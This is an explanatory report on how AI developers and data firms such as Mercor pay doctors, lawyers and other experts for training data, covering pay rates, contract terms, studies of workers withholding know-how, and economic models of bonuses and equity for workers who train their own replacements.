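# Paying experts a share when their work trains AI that can replace them

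## How experts' work becomes training data, and what they are paid today

AI developers pay doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other skilled people for expert data, which is material these people make, or recordings of them at work, that developers use to train or test AI systems on professional tasks. The material includes worked answers, corrections, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. Better data lets a system do more of the job, so the experts may be helping to build systems that compete with them. Most are paid by the hour and have no claim on what the system later earns.

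Some people think contributors should get a share instead, through equity, royalties, licences that professional bodies negotiate, or cooperatives that hold their members' data. Any of these would have to fit into or replace a market that already has prices and contracts.

### Three routes from expert to model

Most made-to-order expert data passes through data firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and micro1. These firms recruit experts as independent contractors, give them tasks that AI developers have ordered, and sell the developers the results. Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment site that matched foreign engineers with technology companies. It switched to supplying training data because AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could write it, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a long report on the Chinese news portal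 凤凰网.

An employer can also record its own staff at work, as Meta has done, and train a system on the recordings. Nobody negotiates a separate price for them.

Developers can also buy existing work from whoever holds the files and the rights, who may not be the person who did the work. News Corp sold OpenAI access to its newspapers for more than $250 million over five years, and the academic publisher Wiley earned $23 million from AI companies for scientific content. Data firms have begun to buy old work too. According to the summary in Ben's Bites' *Mercor asked professionals in fields like entertainment to sell their prior work*, Katherine Bindley reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mercor had asked these professionals for materials from earlier jobs, even where a former employer might own the rights.

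### One task, from interview to training run

The fullest public account of how contractors make training material comes from Mercor, which used its own contractors to build a benchmark. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mercor made APEX, a set of 400 test cases in investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care medicine. Nearly all the paper's authors work for Mercor, so this is the firm's own account of its process, probably at its most careful. APEX is a test rather than a training set, and Mercor keeps the cases private so that developers cannot train on them. But the steps are close to those that contractors and job listings describe for commercial projects.

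Candidates had an interview of 30 to 45 minutes. Those who did well took a paid assessment of one to two hours on writing prompts and rubrics, and Mercor contracted those who passed. It gave them feedback throughout and dropped those who underperformed. The 137 experts who worked on the benchmark averaged more than seven years in their industries.

Each expert wrote a prompt based on their day-to-day work and found or created the documents to go with it. A reviewer then approved the prompt, rejected it or asked for changes. In one banking example, the private equity firm TPG is considering buying a European distributor of heating and cooling supplies. The model receives a spreadsheet and must calculate five figures, including the investors' annual return and the fund manager's cut of the profit, for a sale of the business in fiscal year 2028 and again for a sale in 2029.

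The expert wrote the rubric only after approval, and the rubric then went through its own review. The TPG rubric has ten criteria, one for each figure. An answer meets the first if it puts the investors' annual return for the 2028 sale within 29.49% to 30.09%, where the target is 29.79%. Rubrics in the private set average about 15 criteria. A professional would need an estimated 2.7 hours for the average task and up to 20 hours for the longest.

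No human is needed for scoring, because a second language model marks each criterion as pass or fail. The score is the share of criteria that the answer meets, so an answer with seven of the ten TPG figures right gets 70%.

In a benchmark, the process ends there. In training, the developer has its model attempt a prompt many times, scores the attempts against the rubric, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. Programming was the easy case for this method, 凤凰网 explains, because a computer can automatically check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy until an expert writes one. In many projects, experts are also asked to write an ideal answer, which the developer can give the model to imitate. In its *Contract Lawyer* listing, Mercor asks for both complete contract mark-ups of senior quality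 and objective criteria for grading an AI's contract reviews.

Unlike an hour of legal advice, a rubric can be reused without more of the expert's time. Once the expert has written it, the developer can use it to grade thousands of attempts by this year's model, and then by next year's.

Contractors see much less of the process than this. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to AI and applied to Mercor because she needed rent money. After an AI interviewer asked about her résumé, she signed a contract, agreed to monitoring software on her computer, and joined several hundred people writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria. Each task took hours. Her managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. Handshake warns its contributors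 that projects may start, pause or end as the labs' needs change, sometimes at short notice.

### What the work pays

In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), says its network has more than five million experts. By the company's own figure, about 30,000 work in a given week. In January, Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can't learn 'human skills'*, cited Mercor's website for an average rate of $86 an hour and a total payout of about $2 million a day. By July, according to a press report, Mercor was paying about 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That comes to roughly $930 a week each, or 11 hours' work at the January rate, so for the typical contractor this is a side job.

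Foody also said that Mercor's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). If that figure and the July payout are both right, contractors receive about 70 cents of every dollar that Mercor's customers spend. This estimate is rough because it combines a company claim with a press figure, but it suggests that sharing out only the data firm's margin would not add much to contractors' pay. The larger sums are in developers' earnings from the trained systems and in the value of the companies' shares. Mercor's November round gave employees, who do not include contractors, a chance to sell some of their shares.

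The widest sample of pay rates comes from AITraining.jobs, a commercial job board. On 5 December 2026, its *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* listed a median of $50 an hour and a typical range of $35 to $150, from 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. Pay for similar work can differ greatly. For law, medicine and finance, the site's *The AI Training Rate Card* puts Surge AI at $300 an hour and Volga Partners, a smaller platform, at $24.

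The rates that make headlines are near the top of this range. Bloomberg found recruiters offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Bloomberg also reported that more than 100 former investment bankers built financial models for OpenAI's "Project Mercury" at $150 an hour. PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* cites that report and another, based on internal documents, about a Handshake project with 3,000 to 4,000 contractors in more than 400 job titles. General contributors earned at least $50 an hour and the most sought-after experts up to $500. Handshake's published range for its fellowship, aimed mainly at people with graduate-level expertise, is lower, at $30 to $125. Some projects pay by the task.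 Mercor's *IP Law Expert* listing offers about $1,750 to $2,150 per task, with a weekly bonus for top performers.

Almost all of these are advertised rates, which differ from income because they don't account for the weeks between projects or for work the firm rejects. Under Handshake's *Original Work and Prohibition on Usage of LLMs Policy*, for instance, contributors must keep their notes and drafts for 90 days, and if Handshake concludes that someone used a language model, it pays nothing for that person's time.

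The best data on how experts' fees compare with their ordinary pay come from *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), which uses micro1's own platform records on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, these people earned 15 to 25% more per hour on micro1 than they reported earning in their main jobs. Those with the hardest tasks and the rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while routine tasks carried a premium near zero. Within each profession, the premiums had a Gini coefficient of about 0.38, on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (one person has everything). With field, credentials and experience controlled for, the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter.

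Contractors generally pay for their own insurance, pension and payroll taxes, so if the comparison leaves out what an employer contributes to these, much of the average premium of 15 to 25% could disappear. The data also cover only people who chose to join micro1, so they cannot show what it would take to attract the experts who stayed away.

### What the expert signs away

Reka AI, which trades in this market as Claru AI, has published its full contributor contract, the *Annotator Master Services Agreement*. Under the agreement, the contributor accepts each project at a fixed fee. Claru has 30 days to review the work and can ask for a revision; if the second attempt also falls short, it can reject the work and end the project. It has up to 60 days after acceptance to pay. Claru owns everything the contributor makes from the moment of creation, and the contributor irrevocably assigns all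 rights, gives up any credit as author, and accepts having "no rights or interest in any models" trained on the work. Claru also treats its guidelines and quality standards as trade secrets, so a contributor may not use what they learned from them to advise anyone else on labelling data.

Other firms have published similar terms. Handshake and its partner labs own all materials that contributors create in the programme. A researcher who cites their own publications in a task also grants a royalty-free licence to train on those publications. Mercor's contractors sign an agreement that covers confidentiality and the assignment of inventions. On its *Legal Support* page, Mercor tells anyone who wants a clause removed that the agreement is standard for everyone and that the company cannot amend it. Under an undated version of Mercor's *Terms of service*, the pay it offers is "final and binding",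 and workers may not take jobs with its clients for two years without its consent.

Firms that now hire surgeons and corporate lawyers to produce training data use much the same rights clause as Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small, low-paid online tasks. Under Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, all rights in a piece of work pass to the customer as soon as the worker performs it. If the law leaves any rights with the worker, the worker hands them over with no right to further payment.

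Under terms of this kind, the intellectual-property lawyer at Mercor receives a single payment of about $2,000 for a finished task, whether the buyer uses it in one experiment or in every model it trains for the next ten years. The lawyer would find it hard to enforce even a contract that promised more. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?*, a February 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives, describes contractors working in secret under heavy non-disclosure agreements. People in Katya's position never learn who the buyer is, so they cannot tell whether a product built on their work is making money.

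Contractor status is in dispute. In May 2025 a proposed class action in California accused Surge AI of treating its annotators as contractors to avoid the minimum wage, overtime pay and rest breaks it would owe employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). A win would give the workers those protections but would not by itself give them any rights in the models.

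### Who gets the money in the large data deals

People whose work is sold as part of an archive often get nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, gathered the terms of 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that only 7 paid the original creators. They report that the other 17 paid only intermediaries, such as publishers that employed the journalists or websites where users had posted.

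The count deserves some caution. Both authors work for Open Data Labs, a data company, and their own table does not quite support the headline. They mark eight deals as paying creators, nine as not paying them, and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. Those seven are hardly evidence that intermediaries kept everything. The list also mixes very different transactions, including Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, a collection of free public datasets, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers over books it had used without permission. The table does support the claims that creators got nothing in at least nine of the 24 deals and that clear cases of payment are a minority.

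Terms vary widely among the eight that did pay. HarperCollins licensed non-fiction books to Microsoft at $5,000 a title and split the money evenly with the authors. Le Monde passes 25% of its AI revenue to its journalists, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union leverage. Independent musicians got between €0.30 and €2 a track. Mercor is the only one of the eight that involves professionals who produce new material to order, and it is on the list because it pays them by the hour.

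### Four arrangements and four tests

An equity stake gives contributors shares, or rights to shares, in the AI developer or the data firm, so they gain if the company becomes more valuable. A royalty is a continuing payment tied to the use or revenue of a product that their work helped to train. A professional body, such as a union, guild or association, can negotiate a single licence on behalf of many contributors, with the same price and terms for all of them. A data cooperative is an organisation that its members own and govern. It holds their data, or the rights to it, and decides who may use it.

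Equity and royalties are ways of paying experts, while professional licences and cooperatives are ways of bargaining for them. The two can be combined, so a guild could negotiate a royalty. A cooperative could also sell its members' data for a flat fee, which would give them a larger payment of the same kind they get now. If one form of payment fails, that does not necessarily mean the body that negotiated it has failed.

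Four tests apply to each arrangement. Participation is whether experts agree to contribute, and which experts do, since a scheme that attracts thousands of beginners may still miss the few specialists a developer needs. Effort is how much care and time people put in once they have agreed. Data quality is how accurate, complete, varied and new the material is, and how much it improves the system. More effort does not always produce better data, because a conscientious expert may spend a week on cases the model already handles. Legitimacy is whether the people affected by the system accept the arrangement as fair, both in how it was reached and in how it divides the gains. Those people include colleagues who never contributed but may still lose their jobs to it.

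## How experts respond when they learn their work trains a replacement

An expert who learns that their work is training an AI system can carry on as before, refuse to contribute, or keep doing the job but withhold know-how that the system could learn. Researchers have looked for these responses mainly among office workers, survey-takers and photographers, and much less among the doctors and lawyers who write rubrics for data firms. In the experiments, some people become less willing to contribute when they learn that their work will train AI, but most still agree to.

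### What workers say they would keep back

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) ran the most direct test in *Labor as Capital*. The paper has several drafts, which report different experiments. For the September 2025 draft, they recruited 1,039 full-time US workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Managers and computer specialists were the largest groups, and about 1% of the sample worked in law. Salaried participants earned an average of $86,502 a year.

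These workers had a lot of information they could withhold. In areas such as client interaction and project management, more than 80% said they knew things that their employer had never written down. About 59% had work-related information in personal email or chat accounts that they thought would be useful to their employer.

Participants were randomly assigned to watch one of two animated videos, each about two minutes long. Both videos covered AI that helps with customer calls, files expense reports and makes slide decks, and viewers of both learned that AI might replicate some of what they do. Only the treatment video showed how AI can learn these skills from recordings of customer calls, workers' screens and consultants' slides. A difference between the groups' answers should therefore come from learning that their own data could teach AI to do their tasks.

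The treatment script also covered the employer's ownership of the data, a model's ability to keep using a worker's expertise after the worker leaves, and the owner's freedom to copy the model anywhere. Some of the effect may come from these points about ownership, which are important to any proposal to give workers a share.

After the video, participants rated how willing they were to share what they knew with their employer and said how they would change their behaviour if the employer monitored their work. The p-value in the last column is the chance of a gap at least that large if the video had made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

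| Response | Control video | Treatment video | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling to give a recorded demonstration of their skills | 12.2% | 14.7% | 0.24 |
| Unwilling to document their work in detail | 9.7% | 14.0% | 0.03 |
| Unwilling to accept additional monitoring | 19.5% | 24.2% | 0.07 |
| Unwilling to share work-related personal messages | 18.2% | 23.9% | 0.08 |
| Unwilling to share work-related personal AI prompts | 17.9% | 24.0% | 0.06 |
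| Would work more slowly if monitored | 11.4% | 13.3% | 0.36 |
| Would do lower-quality work if monitored | 7.5% | 7.7% | 0.88 |
| Would use monitored systems less | 18.2% | 22.9% | 0.06 |

Only the refusal to document work meets that standard on its own. Cullen and colleagues also averaged the five kinds of unwillingness into one index, which showed a statistically significant rise from 12.8% to about 17%. This is the 35% increase in withholding that the draft is known for. It amounts to about four more refusals per hundred requests, and more than 80% of the treated workers' answers weren't refusals.

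The three rows on monitored work are weak evidence at best, but in them almost nobody planned to do worse work because of the video. The workers who reacted were more inclined to move their work off the shared folders and official chat channels where the employer could record it. An employer might therefore see no drop in output but still end up with a poorer record of how its best people do their jobs.

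These answers are all stated intentions, and the video's content was mostly new to the people who gave them. Before watching, only 9% of the sample correctly answered all three questions about how AI developers depend on human data. A lawyer writing rubrics for Mercor already knows about that dependence, so the results apply better to employees whose bosses routinely record them than to contractors who have signed up to train AI.

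### What people do when the choice is real

The same draft also reports a choice closer to a real decision, because everyone in the sample earned money by answering surveys. The researchers described a venture to build an AI that would answer surveys in people's place, and asked participants for permission to use their responses from that day to develop it. About 95% of the control group and 92% of the treated group agreed, a difference that was only marginally significant.

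They then asked what each participant would charge for a 100-minute follow-up survey to train the AI. A randomly chosen half of the sample had also read a reminder that the researchers might use other people's data if the price was too high. Among people who had not seen the reminder, the control group wanted about $49 on average and the treated group about $63. Among those who had, the averages were $37 and $42. Neither gap between treated and control workers is statistically significant. The reminder lowered the control group's average price by about $12, nearly as much as the video raised it among people who had not seen the reminder. Competition between sellers is also central to the paper's bargaining model.

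For the draft of 30 March 2026, the researchers ran an experiment with 971 Prolific participants, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Half watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including participants' own survey responses. The other half watched an equivalent video that left this out. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for their past survey data. In the first group 41% refused, compared with 25% in the second. Those told about AI training were also significantly less willing to take future surveys at their existing wage.

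The gap of 16 percentage points is much bigger than the three-point gap in the earlier draft, and this time refusing cost people money. But in the earlier experiment, researchers asked only for permission to use one day's answers and offered no separate payment. In the later one, they offered $10 for past data, and a quarter of the people who had not heard about AI training still refused. That is about five times the share of controls who refused in the earlier draft, so people probably found the later request more intrusive, regardless of AI training.

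The March result is the best evidence that some people will give up money to keep their data out of a system that could replace them. It doesn't show what, if anything, would persuade them to contribute. Someone who refuses $10 might accept $50 or a share of revenue, or might refuse at any price, and these possibilities have very different consequences for a profit-sharing scheme.

Survey answers are also very different from professional judgement. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying that judgement, with 61 college-educated professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing. In a simulation lasting about an hour, each handled a problem from their own field. The human resources staff, for example, dealt with an employee who complained privately about a manager and asked them not to file the complaint. Participants wrote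 what they would do, explained their reasoning, and discussed it with two simulated coworkers. A language model then turned all this into a list of reusable "knowledge points", which the participants could correct.

At the end, participants decided whether their organisation could put the material in a repository. Half had learned that human professionals would reuse it, and half that AI systems would. In the human group, 30 of 31 people (97%) gave permission, compared with 23 of 30 (77%) in the AI group. The organisation was imaginary, but results were broadly similar when the researchers also asked about adding the material to an actual repository.

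The groups were so small that the gap between them is only about six people, and the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Participants may also have been more willing to agree because they were already in a paid study. Still, the reasons they gave are consistent with the gap. Five people in the AI group mentioned the fear of being replaced, compared with one in the human group. People in the AI group also expected to lose more of the influence that came with their expertise. Half of the human group mentioned helping others as a benefit of sharing, but only about a quarter of the AI group did.

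Those who agreed to AI reuse did not choose clearly different material to release. Participants in both groups were most protective of conversations, which could contain private feedback about employees or make little sense out of context. In this experiment, the prospect of AI reuse mostly affected whether people took part and had little visible effect on how much participants shared.

Song and colleagues also asked what would make participants more willing to share their knowledge. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing, receiving credit whenever someone reused their knowledge averaged 6.07 in the AI group and 4.97 in the human group. The AI group also cared more about being able to correct, restrict or withdraw what they had contributed. One participant wanted a notification each time the system used their contribution. All seven conditions in the study, including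 payment, scored above 4 in both groups.

Cullen registered a larger trial of credit, *Creating AI Coworkers*, at a big consulting firm whose employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the employees get credit for the agents they create, through recognition, visibility and promotion opportunities. In a further, "cooperative" arm, the firm decides at random whether to combine similar agents. The trial began in July 2026 and should end in July 2027.

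### The photographers who stopped uploading

The most detailed long-term record of what contributors did comes from Unsplash, a website with about six million photos that anyone can use for free. In August 2020 it released a dataset covering 25,000 nature photos, explicitly for commercial use, including training AI. Companies could get it with one click. Unsplash also released data on its whole collection, but only for non-commercial research and after manually reviewing each applicant.

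*Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers with and without work in the commercial dataset. The way Unsplash chose the photos helps the comparison. Its head of data told the researchers that he had taken photos that Unsplash's curators had picked and that software had tagged as "nature". He had not sorted them in any particular order, so a photo's popularity and age had no detectable influence on its place in the list.

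Affected photographers left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed uploaded about 40% less each month. People with professional equipment cut back more than amateurs, and successful photographers more than unsuccessful ones. Photographers with several images in the dataset reduced their uploads by almost twice as much as those with one.

Peukert and colleagues checked the same photographers' Instagram accounts and found no matching fall, so a general loss of interest in photography is an unlikely explanation. The effect also grew as powerful image generators became widely known. Perceived competition from AI is the obvious reason, but around the same time, in October 2022, Unsplash launched a subscription service that may have drawn some of the better photographers away from free uploads. The service can pay accepted contributors, and its licence forbids AI training.

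The photos also changed. Peukert and colleagues used keywords to measure how closely each new upload resembled what was already on the site. Individual photographers uploaded a narrower range of images than before, but their images were no less novel. Across all affected photographers combined, variety fell by about 5% and novelty by about 30%, mostly because of a change in who was still uploading. Peukert and colleagues roughly estimate that opening the entire catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the flow of new photos and tripled the number of near-duplicates within a year.

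This is observed behaviour, and the change is larger than any in the surveys. But stopping was easy, because Unsplash did not pay for ordinary uploads, so the photographers lost no income by leaving. The study measures the damage from using people's work in AI without paying them, but not what effect payment would have had. A photographer who resents unpaid use might have welcomed a fee, a royalty or neither.

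Contributors can also stay and change what they provide. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people played the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing, so turning down even a low offer costs money. The sums ranged from $1 to $6, and each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

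Participants who believed their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers. They gave up money to teach the system to be fair, even when they would never deal with it themselves. Nobody in these games was protecting a job, so their motive was quite different from that of experts who withhold knowledge, but the finding still matters for the quality of expert data. A doctor who writes a rubric may demand more caution than they manage on a busy ward. The AI would then learn how the doctor thinks medicine should work, which could make the data better or worse depending on what the developer wanted.

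### Meta records its own staff

Employees can't leave an employer as easily as photographers can leave a website. In April 2026, Meta began installing tracking software on its US employees' work computers to gather training data for AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*. The software, part of a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional snapshots of the screen.

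Employees had good reason to connect the recordings with their jobs. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes an internal memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. At first, Meta gave staff no way to opt out of the recordings.

In May, flyers at several of Meta's US offices called its employee-tracking programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" and urged staff to sign a petition, according to TNW (2026), which drew on reporting by Reuters. Meta was about a week away from laying off roughly 10% of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed that month, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, and the total later passed 1,800.

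The petitioners objected mainly on grounds of privacy and consent. *Petition against Meta's employee training data collection for ML models*, posted by reasonableklout, demands that Meta stop collecting the data and complains about missing privacy reviews. Employees worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the recordings to build systems that could replace them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), which draws on Business Insider's reporting.

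In early June Meta made a small concession by letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and summarised by Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The organisers said they wanted the whole programme scrapped. Meta did pause it on 22 June, but because sensitive data from the programme had been open to the whole company, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. A Meta engineer had found that colleagues could access the recordings, including private conversations.

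The programme was still suspended two months later. Meta has said that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed, but has not said whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected.

The data leak stopped the programme, though people often credit the workers' protest. The protest did win the 30-minute pauses and the exemptions, and it may have made the programme harder to defend after the leak. Signing was real behaviour and took some nerve with layoffs a week away, but the signers were a small minority of the company's tens of thousands of employees. It is unknown whether staff also changed how they worked while the software was running.

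The episode provides little evidence about how pay affects people's objections, because Meta recorded them as part of their existing jobs, with no choice and, according to published accounts, no extra pay. A voluntary, paid version of the programme would be needed to distinguish those who objected to training a replacement from those who objected to doing it without extra pay, or to having their passwords recorded.

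### Why many experts sign up anyway

Tens of thousands of professionals train AI for money, knowing what the work is for. Any account of how experts respond has to explain why these people accept the work as well as why others refuse it.

The most obvious reason experts do this work is pay. Professionals on micro1 reported earning more per hour there, on average, than in their main jobs. AI has already replaced some contributors, such as the writer Katya. A writer in that position protects very little by withholding her know-how, because the clients who used to pay for it have gone.

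Refusing also achieves little when others can do the task. A tax lawyer who turns down a project loses the fee, and the developer hires another. The Prolific workers seem to have understood this, since they cut their prices after one sentence about competition. An expert can dislike the arrangement and still sensibly take the money, so a signed contract is weak evidence that the expert thinks the deal is fair.

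Other contributors like the idea of sharing their knowledge with AI. Of the 30 professionals whom Song and colleagues asked to do so, eight mentioned benefits to other people, and five of those explicitly saw value in sharing through AI. One had no problem adding to AI because it drew on information from many sources, which made it extremely useful at work. Song and colleagues also cite exploratory interviews by Renggli and Wäfler in which workers named the chance to learn as a reason for giving an AI their knowledge. These samples are small, and the people in them were not working for data firms, so they show that such motives exist but not how common they are among paid contributors.

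Nobody has counted the surgeons and senior bankers who saw the advertisement and ignored it, or asked them whether a share of the proceeds would have changed their minds. On Unsplash, the professionals and the most successful photographers pulled back the most. If medicine and law are similar, a data firm could have plenty of applicants and still miss many of the specialists it most wants. Reluctance among these specialists could explain the higher premiums for rare credentials on micro1, although the difficulty of their tasks may be enough to explain them.

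## What wages and bonuses do to effort and data quality

A developer that wants better expert data can pay experts higher fees, add a bonus for good work, or promise a payment once the system has learned the job, all without giving them a share of future earnings. Equity and royalties are worth the trouble only if they improve the data more than the same money would as ordinary pay.

*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, October 2026) is a mathematical model of how pay affects an employee who trains the AI system that will take over their job. It builds on a well-known 1984 model by Shapiro and Stiglitz, in which firms pay more than workers could get elsewhere so that workers have something to lose if they are caught slacking.

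### A job that ends when the worker succeeds

The worker in the model can shirk, cooperate or obstruct. A worker who shirks makes no effort, so the firm gets no output and the AI gets nothing to learn from. One who cooperates does the job in a way that lets the AI learn it. One who obstructs does the job but keeps the AI from learning it, for instance by leaving out the context behind a diagnosis or by dealing with customers on channels the firm doesn't record. Cooperating and obstructing take the same effort. Once the AI is trained, it takes over and the worker's job ends.

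To prevent shirking, the firm has to make the job worth keeping. A worker's rent is how much they gain from the job beyond their next best option, so it is also what they lose if they are fired. Suppose doing the job properly is a burden equivalent to losing $8,000 a month, and the firm catches and fires shirkers at a rate of 0.5 a month, or after two months on average. Shirking spares the worker $8,000 a month but carries an expected loss of 0.5 times their rent each month, so the rent has to be at least $16,000 to deter it. In general, the rent has to be at least c/s, where c is the monthly cost of effort and s is the monthly rate of detection.

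Now suppose the firm adds an AI system that will finish training at a rate of 0.1 a month, or after ten months on average, if the worker cooperates. Working hard now carries a risk of job loss at a rate of 0.1, because it helps complete the training, and shirking avoids that risk. Shirking therefore adds only 0.4 to the rate of job loss compared with working hard, so the job has to be worth $20,000 to deter it (0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000). If m is the rate of training, the necessary rent rises from c/s to c/(s − m).

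The worker is $4,000 better off than without the AI, even though their own work will eventually end their job. Faster training costs the firm more. The rent is $32,000 if training takes four months on average instead of ten, and $80,000 if it takes two and a half. At two months, hard work would end the job as quickly as shirking does, so no wage would be high enough to make the worker choose hard work.

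A firm whose AI system learns slowly might pay a worker more than their output is worth, because the worker is also building an asset for the firm. If the system learns quickly, the firm might refuse to pay that much and hire nobody, so the job disappears even though the AI never learned to do it.

In the bargaining model of Cullen and colleagues, AI lowers wages when the employer owns the data. This model differs from Gans and Landry's mainly in when pay is set. Cullen's workers negotiate after the system has learned, when the employer needs them less, while Gans and Landry's workers agree their pay when they are hired. Gans and Landry point out that wages in a single company could rise during training and then fall for anyone who stays on.

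Some evidence fits the prediction of higher pay during training. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues) links US firms' 2022 and 2023 survey answers about AI to workers' wage records. Workers in jobs exposed to AI gained on average compared with other workers, particularly in occupations where firms developed AI in-house. But firms that build their own AI may be growing faster for other reasons, so this is not a test of the model.

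### Why a higher wage does not stop obstruction

A worker who obstructs earns the same wage for the same effort as one who cooperates, and only the length of the job differs. Suppose the firm detects obstruction at a rate of 0.05 a month, or after 20 months on average. A cooperative worker then keeps the job for ten months on average and an obstructive one for 20, so obstruction pays better. Raising the wage doesn't help, because it also makes each extra month in the job more valuable.

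Workers in the model obstruct training whenever it moves faster than the firm detects obstruction. A firm that pays only wages must therefore get better at detecting obstruction or slow the training down, which in this example means taking at least 20 months on average. The firm may also choose slower training because, beyond a certain speed, going faster adds more to the worker's rent than to the total gain.

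In the model, the firm trains its AI slowly enough that nobody gains by obstructing the training, so nobody does. If real firms behave this way, a manager could truthfully report no sabotage even though the company was training its AI far more slowly than the technology allowed.

Real workers do seem able to limit the data their employers record about their work. In a survey that Gans and Landry cite, 91% of full-time US workers named at least one way they could do this, most often talking off the record or writing less detailed documentation.

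### A bonus for finishing

A completion bonus is paid when the AI system has learned the job. In the model, it solves both problems if it is at least as large as the worker's rent without AI, which is $16,000 in this example. A bonus of that size replaces the rent the worker loses, so completing the training costs them nothing. The wages in the table are based on a worker who discounts future income by 1% a month.

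| | No AI | AI, wages only | AI, with completion bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly wage | $8,160 | $10,200 | $8,160 |
| Payment on completion | None | None | $16,000 |
| Worker's rent | $16,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 |

With the bonus, the firm can train as fast as the technology permits and pay the same monthly wage as before. The worker is no better off than if the AI had never existed, and $4,000 worse off than under wages alone. With the detection rate of 0.05, a smaller bonus of about $8,900 would also be enough to prevent obstruction, and the worker would keep a rent of about $17,800.

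This kind of completion bonus compensates workers for losing their jobs, and its size doesn't depend on how much the AI later brings in. A worker would get $16,000 even if the trained system brought in $100 million. In this model, the firm doesn't need to offer experts a share of that money to secure their cooperation, so experts who think they deserve one would have to argue for it on grounds of fairness or bargain for it.

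Workers may not believe the firm will pay a promised bonus, because once the system can do the job, the firm saves money by denying that a given worker's cooperation completed it. Gans and Landry expect such bonuses only where completion can be verified and the firm can commit to a large enough payment.

Verification would be hard for most of the systems developers are now building, because there may be no single day on which a system has "learned the job". An AI agent may handle routine insurance claims well in March and unusual ones in September, and still need a person for appeals a year later. The parties could instead tie the payment to something outsiders can see, such as a score on an agreed test or the elimination of the worker's position. But a firm that wanted to avoid paying could stop training just before the system reached the score, or dismiss the worker for some other reason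 first.

### When thousands of people train the same system

The model assumes there is one worker and that the AI cannot learn the job without them. This may be roughly true of an engineer who alone understands an old factory, but it is far from true of a lawyer who is one of several thousand people writing rubrics. If everyone else carries on, the system will finish its training whatever this lawyer does. Cooperating doesn't make them lose the job any sooner, so they have no reason to obstruct and the firm has no reason to pay extra rent. In the example, the necessary rent falls back to $16,000.

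A large group can regain some of this power if its members act together. Tenev (2025) models a manager who wants workers to put effort into vetting a new technology before they choose whether to use it. The workers shirk when they can coordinate, because replacing many of them at once is too expensive. Similarly, the threat of ordinary dismissal is much less credible against a whole department of reluctant radiologists than against one.

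Both models of incentives are theoretical. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* that Gans and Landry neither measure how often employees resist nor compare actual bonus schemes. The best-known evidence on how pay affects real work comes from jobs unrelated to training AI.

### Piece rates at a windscreen company

Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, switched its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. It paid them about $20 per piece of glass on average, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) followed 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because Safelite made the switch gradually, he could compare the same people's output under both kinds of pay.

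Safelite's installers averaged 2.69 units a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates. After adjusting for the month and year, Lazear put the overall increase in output at 36%. The same installer produced about 20% more after the switch and earned 9.6% more. The rest of the increase came partly from the most productive installers becoming less likely to leave relative to the others, and partly from how Safelite introduced the scheme. In the published version of the paper, Lazear (2000) put the overall increase at 44%.

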